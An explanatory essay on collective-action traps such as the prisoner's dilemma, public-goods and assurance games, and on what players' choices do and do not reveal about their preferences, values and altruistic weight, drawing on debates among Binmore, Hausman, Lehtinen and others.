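# What Choices in a Collective-Action Trap Reveal About Values

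## Collective-action traps, preferences and values

A collective-action trap is a situation in which people who each make their best move, given what the others do, end up with a result they all rank below another they could reach together. Economists and philosophers have studied these traps since the early 1950s, mostly with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Some have examined whether making the harmful move in a trap shows that a person wants the harmful result or only that they had no better move.

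A student may open TikTok every day and still wish that nobody on her campus used it. If she alone deleted the app, she would miss the jokes and invitations that other students share there, but if everyone deleted it, she would have nothing to miss. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls such an app a "product market trap" and reports an experiment in which many American college students were in her position. An economist who treats use of a product as a sign of benefit would conclude that the app makes her better off, but she would say that it makes her worse off. What her daily use is evidence of depends on the alternatives she had.

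### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a trap is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose one of two moves without knowing the other's choice. A player cooperates by making the move that would be best if everyone made it, and defects by making the move that is best for oneself whatever the others do. Each cell of the table gives the payoff of the player who picks the row, followed by the payoff of the player who picks the column.

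| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do or know how Column ranks the outcomes. Column is in the same position, so both defect and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

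An equilibrium is a set of moves from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. A player who switches alone from mutual defection falls from 2 to 1, while one who switches alone from mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4.

The game takes its name from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker made up for an audience of psychologists at Stanford, in which two prisoners can each stay silent or confess and testify against the other. The game itself is slightly older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. In comments on the draft report, John Nash pointed out that this left open what a rational player would do in a single round. The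 distinction matters for inferring motives from moves, because in a long series a selfish player can cooperate today to get cooperation tomorrow. The table therefore describes a trap only if the players meet once or ignore the future.

The payoffs in the table show how each player ranks the outcomes. Only the order matters for the argument above, so 100, 99, 2 and 1 would describe the same game as 4, 3, 2 and 1. The numbers also do not allow comparisons between people, so Row's 4 need not be worth as much to Row as Column's 4 is to Column. Most importantly, the payoffs must already include every consideration that could affect a player's choice, apart from beliefs, as Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain in *Philosophy of Game Theory*. If Row would feel so guilty about exploiting a cooperator that she ranks that outcome below mutual cooperation, her payoff for it is below 3 and she is not in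 a prisoner's dilemma.

An experimenter can pay players $4, $3, $2 and $1 in the pattern of the table, but cannot fix how they rank the results. If a player cooperates in such an experiment, her move alone does not show whether she is acting against her own ranking or has a ranking that differs from the order of the dollar amounts.

### Public goods

Most traps outside the laboratory involve more than two people. People benefit from clean air, national defence and public health whether or not they helped to pay for them. The usual model is the public-goods game. Suppose four players start with 20 units each, and each may put any number of them into a common pot. Every unit in the pot returns 0.4 units to each player, including those who gave nothing.

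A player who gives one unit gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The trap depends on both the player's loss and the group's gain. The giver would gain if each player got back more than 1 per unit, and the group would lose if each got back less than 0.25. The next table shows one player's final holdings, assuming each of the other three gives either everything or nothing.

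| Other players who give all 20 | This player keeps 20 | This player gives 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

Keeping beats giving by 12 units in every row. Yet if all four players give, each ends with 32 units, compared with 20 if all four keep. The game has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, but players can contribute any amount from 0 to 20. This lets researchers measure how much a player gives, whereas the two-player version records only whether they give.

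The constant gap of 12 is a simplification, because in some traps the reward for defecting depends on what others do. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", herdsmen share an open pasture, and each gains the whole income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage. The reward for defecting grows as others show more restraint, since an extra cow is worth more on a better pasture. Two people who care equally about their neighbours could therefore behave differently just because one person's neighbours show more restraint.

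### The assurance game

People can be caught in a collective-action trap even when they would be happy to cooperate. Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to stay at his post if he expects the others to stay at theirs, and to chase a hare if he expects them to wander off. Game theorists call this the stag hunt or the assurance game.

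Changing a single payoff turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a lone defector gets 2 instead of 4 and the rest of the table stays the same, Row gets 3 by cooperating with a cooperator and only 2 by defecting, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. Against a defector, Row still gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Row's best move now depends on what the other player does, and "defect" here just means the safe move of going alone. The game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer the first.

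Row's choice now depends on her beliefs about Column. If she thinks that Column will cooperate with probability *p*, and if the sizes of the payoffs count as well as their order, then cooperating is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average. Defecting is worth 2 for certain, so she should cooperate if *p* is above one half. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed hunt nothing, so the threshold is three quarters. A hunter could therefore rank the shared stag above everything else, believe that her partner is 70 per cent likely to stay, and still sensibly go after the hare.

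The student with the app may be in this position. In Bursztyn and colleagues' model, a person who stays off a platform feels worse as more people join, and she joins only when the number of users passes a critical mass. If the whole campus quit, such a student would not want to return. Another student might use the app however many others did, yet still wish that nobody, including him, had it. He is in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Both students open the app each morning, so their screen time would not distinguish them.

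### Choice, preference and value

Understanding what choices in a collective-action trap reveal requires distinguishing between what people do, what they prefer and what they value, though people often treat the three as interchangeable in everyday speech.

A choice is an observed act, which depends on a person's preferences, beliefs and available options. A preference ranks one alternative above another. A value is something a person cares about and would give as a reason for wanting something, whether or not it decides a given choice.

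A person's preferences can differ from her values without her being confused about either. Suppose a woman cares about clean air in her city and gives it as her reason for wanting fewer cars on the road. On a wet Monday she can drive to work in fifteen minutes or wait forty for a bus. She prefers to drive, so she does. Her preference is sincere, and so is her concern for the air, which one car hardly affects. She may also prefer a city where everyone takes the bus to one where everyone drives. This preference fits her value better, but she never gets to make that choice when she commutes.

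A person's choices can also fail to match their preferences. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A because that file is on top, ignoring the contents. An observer would wrongly conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate. Their more extreme example is a person who, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that gives her the least happiness. Her choices are consistent, so an observer could write down a ranking that fits all of them, but it would be the reverse of what she wants. Rubinstein and Salant call a ranking that fits the choices "behavioral preferences" and the person's own attitude "mental preferences", and they hold that economists cannot do without mental preferences. Other economists treat preference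 as nothing more than a pattern in choices.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1991) described a collective-action trap within a single person. Someone wants a snack from a shop that has gelato, sherbet and granola bars. From best to worst, her health-conscious side ranks her options as granola, sherbet, buying nothing and gelato, while her taste for sweets ranks them as gelato, sherbet, nothing and granola. If both sides hold out for their favourite, she buys nothing, though both would prefer the sherbet. Kavka offered this as a plausible picture of how inner conflict can lead to bad decisions. Though it is an illustration more than a finding, it shows that inferring values from choices can go wrong even when one person controls every move.

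### Revealed preference

The usual method of inferring how people rank options from what they do goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. In 1938 he proposed a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Blume and Easley's *Rationality*, 2007). Samuelson started from people's purchases, whereas earlier economists had started from utility, originally a quantity of pleasure, and derived purchases from it.

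Samuelson reasoned that if a shopper chooses *x* when *y* was available, for instance because *y* cost no more, she reveals that she ranks *x* above *y*. He also supplied a check on this inference, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state it in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who has revealed a preference for *x* over *y* should not reveal a preference for *y* over *x* on another occasion.

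For example, suppose coffee costs $2 a cup and tea $1, and a shopper buys four coffees and two teas for $10. She could have bought two coffees and five teas for $9, so her choice reveals a preference for the first bundle. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two coffees and five teas for $12, although her old bundle would have cost only $8. This reveals the opposite preference, so an observer cannot infer one stable ranking from the two purchases. Her tastes may have changed, or she may have bought for a guest.

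Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the check in 1950 by extending it to chains of choices, so that a shopper who reveals a preference for *x* over *y* and for *y* over *z* must not reveal a preference for *z* over *x*. In 1967, Sydney Afriat considered the realistic case of an observer with only a finite list of purchases. He proved that a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition holds exactly when some utility function fits the whole list.

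However, Blume and Easley point out that an observer can't infer anything from a person's consistency over one collection of menus about what she would pick from a menu outside it. To do that, the observer has to assume that she chooses by a ranking that stays the same from one menu to the next. They say economists often praise the austere view that rationality is only consistency, but then explain markets by what people want and believe.

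A player's moves in a collective-action trap do not reveal the preference that makes it a trap, which is her preference for mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Suppose Row could see Column's move before making her own. If Column cooperates, she chooses between 3 and 4. If Column defects, she chooses between 1 and 2. She never gets to choose between mutual cooperation (3) and mutual defection (2), because she does not control Column's move. Rubinstein and Salant make this point about a coordination game, and it applies equally to the prisoner's dilemma.

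### Three possible answers

One view is that people's choices in a trap reveal their values. Choices are better evidence than talk because they have consequences for the person choosing, and a person who takes the larger payoff when it harms her neighbour shows how little she cares about the neighbour's loss. On this view, the hours the student spends on the app say more about her values than her complaints about it. The view would be harder to defend if people who defect willingly gave up something of their own to bring about the outcome in which everyone cooperates.

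A more cautious answer is that choices show preferences but not values. A woman who drives to work prefers driving to taking the bus, given the current bus service and traffic, and an observer can safely use that preference to predict what she will do next Monday. But it doesn't show why she prefers driving or what she would want for the city. Even to infer her preference, the observer must know what she believed and which options she had. A hunter who leaves a stag hunt to catch a hare, for example, may prefer the stag but expect the other hunters to leave.

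The remaining view is that choices in a trap reveal little about either preferences or values. People may defect because they don't care about others, because they expect others to defect, or because one person's restraint would change nothing. On this view, the student's screen time is mostly evidence about her classmates. Finding out what she wants would require asking her or offering her a choice that covers the whole campus.

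## Can a player's preferences be read off the moves?

In *Playing Fair* (1994) and several later books, the game theorist Ken Binmore argues that a player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma prefers defecting by definition, and that a player who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, what people do in the game cannot differ from what they prefer. The philosopher Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes the argument at length and rejects it, although he agrees with Binmore that rational players would defect.

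### Binmore's argument

A newcomer to game theory might take the 4 in the standard table for an amount of satisfaction that makes Row defect. Binmore calls this the "causal utility fallacy". In his view the choice comes first, and the economist writes down numbers afterwards to describe it. Applied to Row and Column, his argument runs as follows:

1. Row's payoff for one outcome is larger than her payoff for another if she would choose it when the other was available.
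2. Suppose Row knew that Column was going to cooperate. If she would then defect, her payoff for exploiting a cooperator must be larger than her payoff for mutual cooperation, so the economist writes 4 and 3.
3. Suppose Row knew that Column was going to defect. If she would defect again, her payoff for mutual defection must be larger than her payoff for cooperating alone, so the economist writes 2 and 1.
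4. Row would make the same move whatever she learned about Column. If she is consistent, she will also make it when she has learned nothing.
5. A consistent player in a prisoner's dilemma therefore defects. If a consistent player cooperates, the economist wrote down the wrong numbers for her, and she was playing some other game.

In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the game trivial and wonders why some scholars feel such a need to deny the obvious.

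His critics accept much of this. Game theorists first model a game by writing down the moves, the information and the payoffs, and then analyse it by working out what the players will do. The payoffs must already cover everything that could motivate a player, so an analyst who writes down a prisoner's dilemma and then suggests that Row might cooperate out of kindness has changed the game. Lehtinen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the most persistent critics of revealed preference, both endorse this rule. Lehtinen (2013) explains in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* that Hausman takes a preference to be a ranking that includes every consideration bearing on a choice except the person's beliefs and the limits on what she can do. The economist Amartya Sen disagrees, because he thinks people can act from duty against their own preferences.

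Hausman even agrees with Binmore about cooperators. He holds that people who cooperate in an experiment with the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are either irrational or not really in a prisoner's dilemma.

Binmore's own account of the experiments shows how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart. *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006) reports that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play. He thinks the experiment triggers a habit from everyday life, where people meet again and can punish those who let them down, so he does not conclude that half of humanity has generous payoffs. He cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public-goods game among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, a strictly enforced custom of village collections for projects such as schools. The Orma contributed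 generously, although nobody in the experiment could punish a player who gave nothing.

An economist could easily fit a utility function to the Orma's gifts. Binmore objects that a function with enough parameters fits any behaviour, and that a fitted function is worth having only if it predicts what the same people do in new situations. He writes of inexperienced players that "it is not useful to model them as maximizing anything at all". On his account, a newcomer's cooperative move may reflect habit rather than a preference about the game she is playing.

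### What the moves leave out

Lehtinen first objects to the words "by definition". Binmore's argument covers only consistent players, but an inconsistent person can also end up in a prisoner's dilemma, and could rank the outcomes exactly as in the table and still cooperate. Lehtinen finds the case for defecting compelling, but it rests on an assumption about how rational people choose, which doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "payoff".

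Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Hausman (2000) argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that attempts to apply it to games show the mistake especially clearly. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) describes preferences as "subjective states that combine with beliefs to explain choices". For example, the hunter's choice to chase a hare depends on his belief that the others will leave.

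Lehtinen illustrates the problem with a two-step game. Player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks one of the two remaining outcomes.

| Player 1's move | Player 2's pick | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 2 | 4 |
| Left | D | 0 | 3 |
| Right | B | 3 | 2 |
| Right | C | 0 | 3 |

Player 2 would pick A on the left and C on the right. Player 1 expects this, so he goes left and gets 2 rather than going right and getting nothing. But he likes B best, and B is on the right. An observer who concluded from his move that he ranks A above B would have his preference backwards.

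The objection that moves reflect beliefs as well as preferences has less force in the prisoner's dilemma than in almost any other game, since Row does best to defect whatever she expects Column to do. But an observer who sees Row defect cannot conclude that she is in a prisoner's dilemma, because she would also defect in an assurance game if she expected Column to defect. To rule that out, the observer would already have to know Row's payoffs.

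Lehtinen also points out that if players follow equilibrium theory, an observer sees very little. Two rational players in a prisoner's dilemma both defect, so the observer sees the same cell of the table every time and never sees the outcomes in the other three. Laboratory players do reach the other cells, but to infer payoffs from their moves, the observer has to assume that they choose as the theory predicts. Lehtinen notes that researchers who use this assumption to measure preferences in an experiment cannot use the same experiment to test it.

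The most basic difficulty is that Row does not control Column's move, so she never chooses between whole outcomes. Yet, as Hausman observes, the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma represent her as preferring the outcomes in which Column cooperates.

Hausman's example, which Lehtinen retells, comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or say nothing. If he says nothing, each gets 2. If he proposes and she accepts, he gets 3 and she gets 1, and if she refuses, he gets 1 and she gets 3. Darcy ranks acceptance above refusal, but none of his choices could show this, because only Elizabeth can accept or refuse. With these payoffs, she would refuse. If Darcy knows this, he says nothing, and an observer sees him not proposing to the woman he most wants to marry.

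Real people, like characters in novels, often have preferences about things they can't control. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who would prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

### Choices outside the game

Binmore has a good reply to much of this. In a passage that Lehtinen quotes, he explains that game theorists usually deduce how people will play a game from what they do in "one-person decision problems". His questions to Row pose such problems. Once she knows Column's move, she is choosing between two results, so her beliefs about Column no longer matter. The experimenter can also ask about outcomes that equilibrium play would never reach.

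The reply also covers the choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which a player never faces in the game itself. Economists can measure a person's payoffs with a reference lottery, in which she chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble between her best and worst outcomes. The experimenter varies the probability of the best outcome until she is indifferent, and that probability becomes her payoff for the certain outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. If 4, 3, 2 and 1 give the sizes of Row's payoffs and not just their ranking, she will be indifferent at two thirds for mutual cooperation and at one third for mutual defection. The experimenter would then know, without having watched her play, that she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

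Lehtinen points out that game theorists hardly ever infer payoffs from observed choices in practice. They write down payoffs that seem plausible, and Binmore says openly that he assumes the payoffs have already been measured. The choices that define the payoffs are then hypothetical. Lehtinen quotes Hausman's comment that an economist who moves from actual to hypothetical choices has given up the ideal of relying only on what can be observed, which was the original appeal of revealed preference.

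Even a real measurement might measure the wrong thing. Sen described a guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the apple when it is the last one. She seems to prefer an apple to no apple and also no apple to an apple. Binmore answers that the economist has described her options badly. She likes apples, but not enough to breach etiquette, and her choices are consistent once "the last apple" counts as a different option. Lehtinen agrees, but points out that nobody could know to redescribe the options without knowing about etiquette, which can't be learned from the guest's choices alone.

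The same problem is worse in a trap, because players may care about how an outcome came about. Row might value mutual cooperation partly because Column trusted her. If an experimenter offers her the same material result from a menu, the trust is missing, and her choice may not match how she ranks the outcome in the game. Binmore tries to solve this by treating consequences as states of mind, so that having an umbrella on a wet day differs from having one on a sunny day. Lehtinen replies that it is much harder to know whether a player minds that another player's selfish move produced her result than to see why weather matters to a person with an umbrella. An experimenter would need to understand the player's state of mind before describing the options to her, and revealed preference was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

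These difficulties vary from trap to trap. A herdsman on a common pasture probably cares much more about grass and cattle than about how his neighbours came to show restraint, so his choices outside the game could be a good guide to his ranking inside it. Two friends who owe each other a favour are a harder case. Even where Binmore's method works, the evidence comes from choices the players make outside the game.

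Lehtinen also objects to using one-person questions to settle how people will play. A player in a prisoner's dilemma does not know the other's move, so an analyst who asks what she would do if she knew it has changed the game, which Binmore tells others not to do. And if analysts may ask about choices that players never face, they may also ask Row to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and she would choose mutual cooperation. Lehtinen offers this as a reason to leave all such questions out of the analysis.

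That comparison is what makes the game a trap, but the two questions in Binmore's argument don't cover it, so Row could give exactly the answers he describes without being in a trap.

### Two games with identical play

A small change to the standard table shows how. Subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
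| **Row defects** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Row now gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, whatever Column does. Each player still gains exactly 1 by defecting, so both defect in both games and end up with 2 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the altered game, 2 is the highest payoff in the table, and mutual cooperation would have left them with 1 each.

Suppose two neighbours both like loud music at night, and each loses 1 by turning it down. If the wall between their flats is thin, each gains 2 when the other turns it down, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the wall is soundproof, each gains nothing from the other's quiet, and they are in the altered game. Both play loud music in either case, so the volume alone would not show whether they would be better off if both turned it down or already have what they want.

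To generalize the example, let *c* be the payoff a player loses by cooperating and *b* be what she gains when the other player cooperates. Her payoff is 2, minus *c* if she cooperates, plus *b* if the other does. She defects whenever *c* is above zero, and *b* doesn't affect her decision because whether she receives it depends only on the other player's move. But mutual cooperation beats mutual defection only if *b* is larger than *c*. With *c* at 1, the players are in a trap if *b* is 2 but not if *b* is 0. If *b* were −5, each would lose 5 when the other cooperated, and both would still defect. More observations of one-shot play would not distinguish these cases, since the moves don't depend on *b*.

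The public-goods game works the same way. If a player gained nothing from other people's gifts, she would still end up with 12 more units by keeping everything than by giving everything, but she would have no reason to want the others to give.

In 2011 Ozan Candogan, Ishai Menache, Asuman Ozdaglar and Pablo Parrilo published a way to split the payoffs of any game with finitely many players and moves into parts. One part, which they call nonstrategic, depends only on what the other players do. In a two-player game, it is a player's average payoff across her own moves, calculated separately for each move the other player could make. If Column cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, Row gets 3 or 4, an average of 3.5. If he defects, she gets 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. Subtracting these averages from her payoffs leaves the part that bears on her decision.

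| Row's payoffs | Prisoner's dilemma, Column cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, Column defects | Altered game, Column cooperates | Altered game, Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstrategic part | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Remainder if Row cooperates | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remainder if Row defects | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The two games differ only in the nonstrategic part of their payoffs. In larger games too, a player's moves don't affect the nonstrategic part of her own payoff, so altering that part never changes which of her moves is best, and the equilibria stay the same. An economist can therefore turn a harmless game into a trap, or the reverse, without changing what a rational player would do in a single round.

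Binmore unintentionally illustrates this with a story about his mother, who would ask when he misbehaved, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He would silently reply that he was not everybody. Her question compares the outcome in which everyone cooperates with the outcome in which everyone defects. Someone who acted on it would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 2, and defect in the altered game, where mutual cooperation pays only 1, so we could tell from the moves which game it was. Binmore thinks it a mistake to choose this way. If he is right, the moves of rational players don't reveal which of the two outcomes they prefer, and that preference determines whether they are in a trap.

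### What would tell the two games apart

Row's behaviour can reveal how much she values Column's cooperation when her moves can influence Column's, for example because the game is repeated. Suppose each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Cooperating is worthwhile if she expects at least one more round on average, which is the case when the chance of another round is at least one half. In the altered game, cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 in every round and gains her nothing, however long the series lasts.

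Lasting cooperation between self-interested players is evidence that they are in the prisoner's dilemma. An observer can infer much less from lasting defection. Binmore relies on the folk theorem, which shows that players who interact indefinitely can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium by punishing defectors. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Neighbours who have never given each other a quiet night may keep playing loud music for years, each sure that turning it down would achieve nothing.

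Offers of payment measure preferences more directly, if money can stand in for payoffs and someone enforces the deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row would pay up to 2 for Column to cooperate, and Column would accept anything above 1. If Row defects and pays him 1.5, each ends with 2.5, more than the 2 each would get from mutual defection. In the altered game, Row would pay nothing. Her offer may understate what Column's cooperation is worth to her, since she has a reason to bargain, but any positive offer distinguishes her from a player with a soundproof wall.

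If a promise would bind both players, Row's willingness to make it shows which game she is in. She would agree to cooperate in exchange for Column's cooperation if that raised her payoff from 2 to 3, and refuse if it lowered her payoff to 1. An unenforceable promise is weaker evidence. She gains 1 by breaking it in either game, so whether she keeps it does not show which one she is in. Asking Column for a promise is slightly more informative, since in the altered game she has no reason to want one.

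A vote on a rule that fixes both players' moves lets Row choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, a comparison her moves alone don't reveal. If her vote decides the matter, she votes for compulsory cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and against it in the altered game. In the same way, the neighbour behind the thin wall could play loud music every night and vote at the next residents' meeting for a quiet hour, with the same preferences behind both choices.

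### Mental states or patterns in choice

A vote is also a choice, so someone who thinks that preferences are patterns in choice could accept it as evidence. There is a wider dispute about whether preferences are anything more than such patterns. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish behaviourists, who hold that words such as "preference" and "belief" only redescribe people's behaviour, from mentalists, who hold that these words refer to something real in people's minds that explains the behaviour.

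Dietrich and List argue for mentalism. Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices should count as evidence in economics, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses what a theory is about with the evidence for it. An archaeologist's evidence consists of pots and other remains, but the theory is about how people lived. A thing may also exist even if nobody can observe it directly. Their 2012 draft gives the example of electrons, which physicists detect by the trails of condensed vapour they leave in a cloud chamber.

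Behaviourism also has recent defenders among philosophers. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) reports and criticises Johanna Thoma's case for it. Thoma argues that economists mostly have data about choices, and that if preferences simply are patterns in those choices, economists need no risky inference from behaviour to minds. They can also stay out of disputes in psychology, and their theory applies to people who make decisions in very different ways.

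Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are a poor match for the mental states of everyday psychology. In one of her examples, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, the economist has to rank very specific options, such as tea before an important meeting and coffee on a relaxed day.

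Beck replies that mentalists can have most of these advantages too. They can identify a preference by how it combines with beliefs to produce choices, without any theory of how the brain does this. A safer inference is also no use if it leads to wrong predictions. In another of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who concluded that she likes wasabi by the spoonful would wrongly expect her to eat it that way again. Beck also stresses that economists use preferences to explain choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then saying that someone chose the dish because she preferred it amounts to saying that she chose it because she chose it.

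The neighbours with the thin wall and those with the soundproof wall make the same moves. If behaviourists count only the moves people make in a single round, then both pairs have the same preferences and there is no fact about which pair is trapped, which is hard to believe. This view would also undermine a test that Gul and Pesendorfer accept, which is to judge an outcome by whether another would suit at least one person better and nobody worse, according to their revealed preferences. Mutual defection fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma but passes it in the altered game, so economists cannot apply the test from the moves alone.

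Behaviourists can avoid this result by counting what people would choose if given the chance. As Beck describes the view, preferring one thing to another means that one would choose it in some circumstances where the other was available. The trapped neighbours are then the ones who would pay for quiet next door or vote for a quiet hour. This position is reasonable, but it requires looking beyond the moves in the game to find out whether the players are in a trap.

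Mentalists can say more simply that the neighbours are trapped because of how they rank the outcomes, whether or not anyone calls a meeting. They still need evidence of the ranking, and the moves cannot provide it. Dietrich and List would count what people say as evidence, and they quote the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote in 1955 that people show how they value situations both by their choices and by expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A mentalist can therefore treat the student's complaints about the app she opens every day as evidence of what she prefers, but has to judge how far to trust complaints she can make without giving anything up. A behaviourist would want to know how much money she would accept or pay to have the whole campus quit.

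## What failing to cooperate shows about how much someone cares

A person who defects in a collective-action trap keeps something that would have done other people more good. Her choice puts an upper limit on how much weight she gives their welfare, just as leaving a $30 book on the shelf shows only that it is worth less than $30 to the shopper. It does not show that she doesn't care about them, though observers often conclude this. The limit varies enormously from one trap to another.

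### The limit on altruistic weight

A person's altruistic weight is how much she values a gain to someone else relative to an equal gain to herself. A weight of 0 means she is indifferent to others, and a weight of 1 means she values their gains as much as her own. The economist Francis Edgeworth called it a "coefficient of sympathy" in 1881. In *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) work out what this weight implies for the public-goods game.

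In the four-player game with a return of 0.4 per unit, giving a unit costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three players 1.2 between them. If her altruistic weight is *a*, their gain is worth 1.2*a* to her. She gives if 1.2*a* is more than 0.6, so she needs a weight above 0.5. With *n* players and a return of *m* per unit, she defects when

*a* < (1 − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

The numerator is what a unit costs the giver, and the denominator is what it brings to everyone else. A player with a weight of 0.4 would lose 0.6 by giving a unit and values the others' gain at 0.48, so she keeps it. She cares a good deal about others, since she would pay $39 to bring a stranger $100. But the comparison is the same for every unit, so she keeps all 20, just as a player with a weight of 0 would.

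The limit falls as the group grows or the return rises, because each unit then does more good for what it costs.

| Players | Return per unit | A defector's weight is below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Someone who keeps everything in the group of 40 cares very little about the other players, if she has understood the game. If she did the same in a group of four, she could still care about the others a good deal.

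Most people's weights seem to lie below 0.5. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 32 students 25 tokens in each of ten versions of the game. Students earned 5 cents for each token they kept. The experimenters varied separately how much a contributed token returned to the giver and how much it paid each other player. They estimated that the average student would give up about 10 cents to bring someone else a dollar, a weight of 0.10, and the highest individual estimate they list is 0.45. In one version, which is the game with the limit of 0.5, each of four players received 2 cents for every token contributed. If the estimates are right and the students had all chosen without error, every student on the list would have kept all their tokens in that version, even though most of them cared about the others to some degree.

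Three students contributed nothing in any version. Goeree and colleagues left them out of the list because their behaviour fitted a range of weights, but that range is narrow. In the most favourable version, a student could give up 1 cent to bring three others 6 cents each, so anyone who considered that offer and refused had a weight below about 0.06. A student who contributed in every version except those with a limit of 0.5 would have a weight between 0.25 and 0.5. Several choices at different prices can therefore set both a lower and an upper bound on a person's weight, whereas one defection sets only an upper bound.

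These calculations assume that a person values other people's gains equally whether they are richer or poorer than she is. Many economists use a different model, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having either more or less than others. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles. On average, being ahead by one unit was as bad for people as losing 0.331 units of their own payoff.

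Suppose the other three players have given everything and the fourth considers keeping one unit. Keeping it would gain her 0.6 and put her one unit ahead of each of them. She keeps it if her dislike of being ahead is below 0.6, as it is for the average person in the meta-analysis. If she expects the others to keep their money, giving would cost her 0.6 and leave her behind, so she has even less reason to give. Under either model, a person with ordinary concern for others defects in this game.

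### When one act rarely matters

People who care strongly about fairness can also behave exactly like selfish people when nothing they do would make the outcome fairer. Fehr and Charness (2024), in a review of research on social preferences, describe a market experiment in which one person offers 3 per cent of a sum of money to two others. If either accepts, the proposer keeps 97 per cent, and if both accept, a random draw decides which of them gets the 3 per cent. The proposer gets nothing only if both refuse. Someone who would reject any offer below 40 per cent if he were the only recipient will accept 3 per cent here if he expects the other to accept, because his refusal would not prevent the unfair division.

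Large groups create a similar problem. Suppose 50,000 people live around a polluted lake, and a clean-up will succeed only if enough people take part. Each person loses 1 by taking part and gains 2 if the lake is clean, for a total gain of 100,000. If everyone took part, each would be 1 better off. But turnout has been poor, and one resident estimates that her help has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the clean-up succeeds.

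Her help gives the others an expected benefit of 100,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.1, and her own share of it is negligible. Even if she gives her neighbours' welfare the same weight as her own, she compares 0.1 with the 1 she would lose by going, and stays at home. She would go only if she gave their welfare a weight above 10. Her absence therefore shows only that she does not value each neighbour more than ten times as much as herself, which an observer could have assumed without watching her.

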